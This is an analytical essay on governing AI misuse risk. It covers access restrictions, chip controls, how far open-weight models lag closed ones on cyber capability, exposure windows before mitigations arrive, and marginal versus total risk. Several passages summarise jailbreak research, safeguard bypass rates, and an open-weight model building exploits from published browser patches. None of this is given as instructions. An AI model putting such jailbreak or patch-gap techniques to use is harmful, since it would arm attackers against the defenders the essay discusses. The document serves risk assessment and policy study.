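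A government can also restrict the computing power that developers need to create a capability. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips overseas without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

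Because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, slower releases would also delay the day when anyone can download the next capability. But the rule doesn't take existing models away from anyone. Its effect on access would be measured in months of delay, and the only figure so far is a company's reported expectation about a complete loss of access, which may not happen.

### Why access is an attractive measure

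A developer can count its accounts at each access level without guessing how many terrorists exist or how long they persist, and it can report the figures every week. A regulator who receives them can see the effect of a decision quickly, whereas an uplift trial takes months. The June order, for example, cut the number of people who could use Fable 5 from hundreds of millions to none almost at once.

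Restricting access also works when filters are inadequate. In its June announcement about Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capability. Until such safeguards existed, the company could prevent public misuse of that capability only by withholding the model. That month it released Fable 5 with filters it judged much more effective than those of any earlier model. By November it was holding back newer models because its filters were again inadequate for them.

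A restricted release relies on other barriers, such as account security and honest contractors. The Discord group got past those without needing a jailbreak.

### What a restriction can cost

An access restriction, such as an order or an allow-list, is an output, like filters and published reports, because it is something a developer or government does. The number of people who can actually use the capability is a result, and it can differ from what the order intended, though it does not directly measure harm. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the June order had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order drastically cut access to one model while barely reducing access to the capability.

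Restrictions also shut out people who would make everyone safer. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in their first weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in its Firefox browser with help from Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred partners are at most about 0.1% of that number. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the Discord group got access to the model before the US government's cyber defence agency did.

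A developer can reduce this harm by first admitting the defenders who protect the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also reported that the slowest part of the work was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, so admitting ten times as many partners would not have made software ten times safer. Still, if an access figure counted every excluded user as a gain, a developer would score better by excluding a hospital. Counting defenders separately from everyone else would avoid this.

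Restricting access also concentrates power. Anthropic chose which companies could secure their software first, and its launch partners included several of the world's largest technology firms. Pilz and colleagues warn that the first developers to reach a capability may gain advantages, such as economies of scale, that last even after rivals match their models. When a government controls access, it can exclude people by nationality. Anthropic objected that the June order came without specific details and outside any transparent legal process.

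It is best to restrict only the dangerous capabilities. Fable's users get most of the underlying model's abilities, but not its full abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Published admission criteria, a right of appeal and an end date would help with the remaining restrictions, but whoever decides which applicants are legitimate defenders would still have power over all of them.

### Can restriction last?

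Restrictions also wear off. In *Increased Compute Efficiency*, Pilz and colleagues explain why, by relating the performance *p* of a model to the money *i* spent on computing power for its training:

p = f(i)

The function *f* improves as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. Each year, a developer with a fixed budget can therefore get a better model, and a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

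Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for a language model of a given quality every 10 to 25 months. If both trends continued, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost about $9.5 million to $26 million two years later, and about $280,000 to $3.3 million five years later. A rule would then have to cover far more organisations than the few that could afford to create the capability at the start.

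The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses this trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are most advanced at the time, and these continue to need enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. Preventing misuse usually means restricting a fixed capability, because a novice who can make smallpox is just as dangerous after more advanced models appear.

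Toner's opponents are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose paper she calls an unusually clear statement of the case for nonproliferation. They warn that advanced AI could soon help terrorists kill thousands or even millions of people. In their view, dangerous models must not spread, because some terrorists will try to use them, existing defences can't reliably stop such attacks, and a single success could be catastrophic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models.

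Toner accepts nearly all of this, but not the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to restrict a given level of AI capability forever would likewise require more and more surveillance while providing less and less protection. Toner would instead strengthen defences in the period before a capability spreads.

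Toner does support modest restrictions that lengthen this period, such as keeping the most advanced models private for months or years. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely. She is more favourable to chip controls aimed at the frontier, because they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips even though they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement. The November chip rule makes more sense as a control on the frontier than as a way to stop terrorists from ever getting a given capability.

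Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that for some dangers, no adequate defence may arrive in time. Toner concedes that the time gained might be too short. Pilz and colleagues think that leading developers could use their better models to fix software before weaker models can exploit it, but that attackers may have a large advantage in biology. They accept that a government might have to stop the spread entirely for extreme risks of that kind. Lacking a defence is a good reason to want a permanent restriction, but it does not stop the cost of the capability from falling.

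Toner's argument is therefore the stronger one for judging a rule over several years. Access to a fixed capability will probably rise under a good rule as well as a bad one, much as capability scores do. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happens, the number of people with access will grow however carefully Anthropic vets its partners. A fair test of the rule would measure how long the restriction delayed that growth.

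### When 99% of users are shut out

Suppose a developer blocks 99% of the people who want to use its model, but the remaining 1% includes every attacker. Counting the people with access would show a 99% reduction, even though no attacker has lost access.

The invented example from the risk calculation shows how badly the count can mislead. It has 20 attempts per year, each assumed here to come from a different attacker. The average chance of success was 0.34% without the model, 0.60% with a guarded model and 1.85% with an unguarded one. The two options to compare are a public release with full filters and a restricted release in which the admitted 1% face no filters.

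| Release | Attackers with access | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public, full filters | 20 of 20 | 0.12 |
| Restricted to 1%, no filters | 0 of 20 | 0.07 |
| Restricted to 1%, no filters | 3 of 20 | 0.11 |
| Restricted to 1%, no filters | 4 of 20 | 0.13 |
| Restricted to 1%, no filters | 20 of 20 | 0.37 |

If the developer keeps all the attackers out, the restricted release is safer. If it admits four of them, the public release is slightly safer, even though it reaches a hundred times as many people. If it admits all 20, the restricted release causes about three times as many successful attacks as the public one. Keeping the full filters on for the admitted 1% would reduce that worst case to 0.12 successful attacks, the same as for the public release, so excluding the other 99% would not have prevented any attacks.

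Real vetting is unlikely to admit every attacker, and a lone novice with no employer or laboratory would probably fail it. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can get around it by stealing an employee's login or placing someone at a partner company. Lindner took the Discord incident as a sign that China already had Mythos. He offered no evidence, but a state would have had more ways to get access than a group of hobbyists.

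Access limits should therefore be judged by the share of attackers they shut out, not the share of users. Nobody can count attackers directly, but a regulator can test the barriers they would face, much as evaluators test filters. Testers could apply under false identities, try to take over approved accounts, and record how long the developer takes to notice. If they need three months to get in, an analyst can add those months to the time the residual risk calculation assumes attackers need to evade safeguards.

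## Time between a capability and its mitigations

A rule that only delays the spread of a dangerous capability can still prevent harm if defenders use the delay. A few months may be enough for hospitals and power companies to fix their software before attackers get a new hacking tool. If they do nothing, the same attacks happen a few months later. A regulator could therefore judge a rule by comparing how fast a capability reaches attackers with how fast defenders prepare for it.

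### Three dates

The calculation needs one fixed capability, such as breaking into a typical company network without human help, and three dates:

- t1 is the day the capability first appears in any model, including one the developer has not released.
- t2 is the day people can use it without effective safeguards. This usually happens when a developer releases an open-weight model that has the capability, but a thief could also publish a closed model's weights, or somebody could post a universal jailbreak.
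- t3 is the day adequate mitigations are in place.

The dates give three intervals:

Diffusion lag = t2 − t1

Mitigation lag = t3 − t1

Exposure window = t3 − t2, or zero if the mitigations come first

Suppose a capability appears on 1 January, an open-weight model has it four months later, and defenders need seven months from 1 January to prepare. Attackers can then use the capability for three months before defenders are ready. The table shows how this gap changes if defenders finish two months sooner, if the open-weight model comes out two months later, or both.

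| Case | t2 | t3 | Diffusion lag | Mitigation lag | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 May | 1 August | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| Faster defence | 1 May | 1 June | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Later diffusion | 1 July | 1 August | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Both | 1 July | 1 June | 6 months | 5 months | None |

Either change cuts the window to one month. The model that had the capability on 1 January would get the same capability score in all four cases, so a legislator couldn't use the score to see which policy had worked.

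The time between a capability and its mitigations measures how long the danger lasts, but not how much harm it does. A three-month gap matters more for an attack that takes hours than for one that takes a year of laboratory work, because mitigations that arrive during the longer attack may still stop it.

### Policies that move the dates

Toner's alternative to permanent restriction relies on this kind of delay. Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer can start before t1, as soon as someone can clearly forecast the capability. Delaying the capability's spread or forecasting it earlier can therefore lengthen the buffer.

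A better forecast changes neither t1 nor t2, but it lets defenders start sooner. In the example, defenders who began work on 1 November and still took seven months would finish on 1 June, the same date as if they had kept the original start date and taken two months less. This is a good reason for the EU Code to require companies to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier.

To defend against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security and building the newest models' abilities into common defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. A developer can delay a release with a single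 decision, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years to develop.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out a broader framework. They separate measures that change which capabilities exist and who can get them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread. The second kind, which they call adaptation, can work at three points. In the case of an attack on critical infrastructure:

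1. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through better detection of intrusions and agreements between countries to prosecute attackers.
2. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example through AI-assisted security and sharing information about threats.
3. Remedy limits the damage after a success, for example through backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

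Adaptation changes t3, while controls on development and release change t1 and t2. Bernardi and colleagues want both, but they expect the controls to weaken as training gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models, each with more computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Some adaptation is unplanned, as when pedestrians become more careful around cars, but speed limits and safety campaigns also helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain.

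### How far behind are open-weight models?

Only the diffusion lag, of the three intervals, is measured regularly, as the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own cybersecurity results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well, and took the time between the release dates as the lag.

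They first used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February at all four levels, putting it four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

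The other tests used simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main test has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it can't follow a long plan rather than because it can't hack.

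Together, the tests show a lag of four to seven months. In the institute's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Defenders who need seven months to prepare would have been exposed for at most one month with the 2025 lag, but could now be exposed for up to three.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A long run on a simulated network cost around $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker might pay more or less elsewhere. But if the difference is close to this large, an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with an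 open-weight model.

AISI's testers did not tune the open-weight models for the tasks, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than a well-defended real network. The results apply only to cybersecurity. AISI also could not predict how long open-weight models would take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen.

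By September, an open-weight model could do at least part of what had made Mythos Preview alarming. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks on its own. Measured from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the publication of a US government centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, the diffusion lag for this ability was little more than five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the independent non-profit SaferAI had a similar experience with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.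 On safety, it didn’t*.

### Why the figures differ

Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two to 18 months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability and has a similar index for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used the cybersecurity index in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to find the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks. *How far behind are open models?* bases its estimate on 17 benchmarks, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a general judgement.

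| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
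| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 6 to 18 months |

The estimates differ partly because the lag varies by field. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a regulator that used Raschka's three months for hacking would underestimate the lag. The estimates also depend on the tests used. Open-weight models look much closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for a test they have seen.

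The estimates also use different end dates. Raschka's 93 days run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. That figure measures how far behind the best open-weight model is on a given day, so it grows daily until a better one appears. The diffusion lag as defined here ends when the weights are released, because anyone can download the capability from then on. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1, so the lag for this level of general ability was about two months.

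Another difference is the choice of models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release, but an attacker can download a Chinese model just as easily.

The date a capability seems to appear also depends on the testers' effort. In the Lyptus study, one closed model given two million tokens could handle tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours, and given ten million it could handle tasks that would take 10.5 hours. Testers with the smaller budget would have missed much of its ability and dated t1 too late.

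None of these estimates measures the diffusion lag exactly. Raschka notes that a closed model may have a capability for months before its public release, which would make the true lag longer. Weak safeguards on a closed model would make it shorter. FAR.AI could find universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in several fields for a few hundred dollars, and people who did the same would not have to wait for an open-weight model. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, which can delay some attackers. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

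In cybersecurity, four to seven months is a reasonable working range for the time between a capability and its mitigations. Biology has no comparably detailed estimate, and the cybersecurity figures are a poor substitute.

### The cryptography case

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the tests. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which mentioned them in an announcement on 2 December.

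| Date | What the companies disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| t1, discovery | "In recent months", on unreleased models | The exact dates, which both companies are withholding |
| t2, availability to attackers | Access to the findings is restricted | Whether anyone else has found the weaknesses, or when they will |
| t3, mitigation | Both companies' own systems will switch to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, critical systems first | When everyone else will switch |

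Outsiders cannot calculate any of the three intervals from these dates, but they can put a lower limit on one. If the two companies finish at the end of June 2027, their mitigation lag will be nearly seven months plus however long they knew about the weaknesses before the announcement. That is at least about as long as the longest lag AISI found for open-weight models in July. The comparison is loose because AISI counted from the public release of closed models, and these models are unreleased. An advance in mathematics may also spread at a different speed from hacking skill.

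An attacker may not need a model, because a leaked description of the method could be enough, and anyone can copy a description instantly. Another laboratory could make the same discovery, and according to the statement, American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore trying to delay t2 by withholding their methods, tightening security around their best models, and strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop such attacks.

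Defenders already have a replacement. Cryptographers designed "post-quantum" standards to resist future quantum computers, and these use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Organisations still have to install them, which the two companies had planned to finish several years from now. Preparing for quantum computers has therefore shortened the mitigation lag for these weaknesses, but only for organisations that switch. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching may still not protect messages that somebody recorded before the switch and can decrypt later.

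Defenders also received mixed signals about how urgent the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency alone described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true, but an organisation deciding whether to start this month or next year would want to know which to act on.

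### When is a mitigation "in place"?

The two companies' migration shows that t3 is rarely a single day. Some systems will be safe in early 2027, others months or years later, and attackers can target the ones that are still exposed.

Publishing a fix can help attackers until users receive it. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before users get them in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out the flaws and build attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. A regulator who set t3 at the publication of the fix would have declared users safe while the danger to them was growing.

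A better definition of t3 is the date when a fix covers a chosen share of the systems at risk. The share chosen can change the length of the exposure window. Suppose a fix is on half of all devices after one month and on 95% after six. If the diffusion lag is four months, there is no exposure window with a 50% threshold and a two-month window with a 95% threshold. The regulator should choose the share in advance, as companies should with their risk limits, so that nobody can pick the more favorable date afterwards.

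### When t1 is a company secret

A developer may know about a capability long before anyone else does, or may itself be unsure whether its model has it. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to confirm Astra's Critical cyber capability, so even the company could give only a range for t1.

Defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about, so Pilz and colleagues count the time available for society's defences from the day a developer discloses the capability. In the example with a four-month diffusion lag, suppose the developer waits two months before telling anyone. Defenders who need seven months would then finish nine months after t1, and the exposure window would grow from three months to five. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments set up ways for the largest developers to share information about new capabilities with them. A regulator should record the date of disclosure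 as well as the other three dates.

The exposure window runs from t2 to t3, so it doesn't depend on t1. A company that claimed to have discovered a capability two months later than it did would make its mitigation lag look two months shorter, but the exposure window would stay the same. The window is therefore the safest of the three intervals for judging a rule, at least after the event.

### Threats without a defence, and progress without a pause

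Some threats may never have an adequate mitigation, as Pilz and colleagues warn about biology. If t3 never comes, the exposure window never closes, and a rule can only delay t2. Each month of delay still helps, but a regulator shouldn't describe it as time for adaptation unless somebody is building a defence.

Defences that are possible may also come too late. Toner does not expect her approach to work well if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. She also considers how it could fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The diffusion lag would then be close to zero, because people would have downloaded the models before anyone knew what they could do.

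Even a constant lag may become too long. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that continues, defenders who stay about six months behind must prepare for attacks that double in length about every six months. They will keep up only if their tools improve as quickly.

Some people thought the time had already run out by mid-2026. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) saw little point in arguing about access to one closed model when open-weight models were advancing so fast. Uren was right about the direction but slightly early, since AISI still measured a gap of several months in July and GLM-5.3 came later. During that period, partners with limited access to Mythos Preview could look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool, although any flaws they found remained dangerous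 until fixed.

### Would earlier exposure make society safer?

The worked example assumes that defenders would prepare just as fast if diffusion came later. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a reason to doubt this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Narayanan argued that many safety measures make the world more fragile because they aim to keep a danger away entirely. If they fail, people face it suddenly, with no experience of smaller versions. If weak models spread first, defenders can build protections that improve as the models do. Their task is much harder if the first widespread misuse involves a very powerful model. On this view, holding back a weak model by two months could delay both t2 for that model and t3 for its more dangerous successors.

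Cotra replied that this assumes that defenders will win if they get to practise on a series of increasingly strong attacks, and that if this is wrong, there will be a clear warning before it is too late. Narayanan accepted that he was assuming both, and added that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be too little measurement.

Cotra then asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could already talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would prevent such a surprise, and he preferred tighter control over laboratory materials to a pause in AI development. But he could accept some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and open-weight models were not competitive with the best closed ones. If open-weight models were competitive, he said, a pause wouldn't matter, because attackers would have the capability anyway. So even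 someone who favours gradual exposure would delay diffusion when a danger is severe and a delay is still possible.

Narayanan's argument works best for cybersecurity, where small attacks are common, most do limited damage, and defenders can learn something from each one that protects them from the next. In 2025 he thought that cybersecurity was in a fairly good position but that the world was badly prepared for pandemics, even without AI. There may also be no small version of a pandemic to learn from. A model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen gives defenders little practice, and the first model that can help might contribute to a catastrophe.

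Practice on weak models also helps less when capability advances in large steps. The jump AISI saw in April 2026 is evidence that this sometimes happens, even in cybersecurity. A limited release can give some defenders experience with the stronger model before attackers have it. This provides part of the benefit Narayanan wants without the exposure, but only for the organisations given access.

Researchers could measure whether exposure is strengthening defences. Narayanan's proposed template is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems attacked one another and had to defend themselves within seconds. It ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it. He would like such contests to run continuously to show whether attackers or defenders gain more from each advance in AI.

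## One developer's risk and the total risk

A regulator can reduce the risk from one company's models without making the public safer, because attackers may switch to another company's models. A rule about residual risk therefore has to specify whether it is meant to lower one developer's risk or the total risk.

### Three ways to count

Let *R* be the expected harm per year when people can use a given set of models, each with its own safeguards. For a developer called A:

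Absolute risk of A = R(A's models alone) − R(no models)

Marginal risk of A = R(all models) − R(all models except A's)

Total risk = R(all models) − R(no models)

The earlier calculations left out rival models, so the uplift in them was absolute risk in this sense. Adding up every developer's absolute risk doesn't give the total risk, because an attacker who already has one model gains little from a second, equally good one.

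### When attackers pick the easiest model

Suppose three companies offer models exactly as capable as the first model in the invented example, which had 20 attempts per year. Getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself at company A, half as long at B and a quarter as long at C. With linear interpolation between the example's points, an attacker's average chance of success is 0.60% using A, 1.02% using B and 1.35% using C. If attackers know this and can switch freely, they all use C.

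| Change | Model attackers use | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | 0.27 |
| A's evasion cost doubles | C | 0.27 |
| C's evasion cost doubles | B or C | 0.20 |
| C's evasion cost quadruples | B | 0.20 |
| B and C both match A | Any | 0.12 |

If A were the only model, doubling its evasion cost would remove all of its uplift. With B and C also available, doubling it changes nothing, because nobody was using A. Improving C helps until C is as hard to break as B. After that, reducing risk further requires improving B too. Real safeguards differ more than those in this example. FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for one model and above $14,000 for two others.

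### Five models with no safeguards

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with no safeguards, and attackers succeed 0.37 times per year, compared with 0.07 times without AI. If one company withdraws its model, its users move to the other four and the figure stays at 0.37. So each model's marginal risk is zero, or close to zero if a few attackers would fail to switch. But together the five models cause 0.30 extra successful attacks per year, or about 300 deaths if each attack kills 1,000 people. The companies could prevent these deaths only by withdrawing all five models.

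All five companies would exceed a limit on absolute risk, because each would add 0.30 successes per year if it were the only one to release, but only the first to release would exceed a limit on marginal risk.

The same thing can happen gradually as models improve, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If a regulator let each release add at most 0.1 successes per year to what existing models made possible, five releases that each added 0.09 would all pass and together add 0.45.

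### Attackers who don't switch

Some attackers will stay with a well-guarded model. They may not know which model is easiest to break, or may lack the hardware to run a large open-weight one. Suppose half of the 20 attackers in the three-company example always use A and the rest use C. Doubling A's evasion cost then lowers expected successes from 0.195 to 0.169 per year, a drop of 13%.

Attackers also risk detection whenever they try a guarded model. If all 20 started with A, and its developer identified four early enough for the police to stop them, expected successes would fall from 0.27 to 0.22 even if the other 16 moved to C.

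Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), some of the activity was research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic passed information about some of the people involved to the authorities. These people used Claude even though less guarded open-weight models were available, which shows that some attackers don't switch to such models. The cases can't show how many do, because Anthropic doesn't see the people who go elsewhere.

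### What Kimi K3 adds to the total

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking work the institutes asked for. For comparison, the institutes tested the leading US models with their outer safeguards switched off, though the public versions have them on.

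| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress towards attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. For such attacks, someone willing to switch to Kimi K3 no longer has to get past anyone's safeguards. Better filters on the US models can still stop people who keep using those models or who want a more reliable model than Kimi K3.

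Kimi K3 could not take full control of a browser, so the US models' safeguards still protected against attackers who wanted to do that. This protection lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same, and by September GLM-5.3 could already build complete, working attacks. The UK institute describes the risk from open models as "persistent and irreversible".

One company's decisions can also affect what a rival's model can do. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would have reached the training data. If the accusation and the explanation are both right, a test of Fable alone would miss that its release raised the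 total risk by helping a rival build a stronger open model, and that its filters kept the increase smaller.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic originally committed to an acceptable level of absolute risk. From September 2023, it described its policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, took this to imply that the company would pause if its safeguards fell short. The policy always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

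Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the reasoning. If one developer paused and others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

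The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological and chemical weapons, the plan and the recommendation are similar. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security, and it expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers be able to stop even well-funded teams from reliably jailbreaking a model or misusing stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and help policymakers prepare for the most likely threats.

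Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method that could find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical filters at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October, almost three months early.

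Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The strongest commitments of this kind apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic alone has such a model, or soon will, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

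The company is still free to hold back in other cases. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but in November Amodei disclosed a pause in general releases, which shows that a company can act on its own absolute risk without having promised to.

### The grounds for "low"

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations and acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models make Anthropic's marginal contribution small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. When the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

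The "low" rating in the August 2026 report covers both known and novel biological and chemical weapons, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull.

According to thezvi, Anthropic supports the rating with three estimates about novel weapons: a 1% to 10% chance that a given group attempts to build one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplied together, these give a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. For all groups together, Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate. The figures seem to describe the whole threat rather than the part that Claude adds, so they are closer to a total than to an absolute risk. Thezvi considers several of them too low and expects many more attempts if success becomes likely.

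The rating also depends on Anthropic's filters, and a lapse in filtering led the company to correct an earlier rating. In February it called the risk "very low", but it has since changed that to "low" because the February report had not considered the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms during the lapse, which lasted eleven months.

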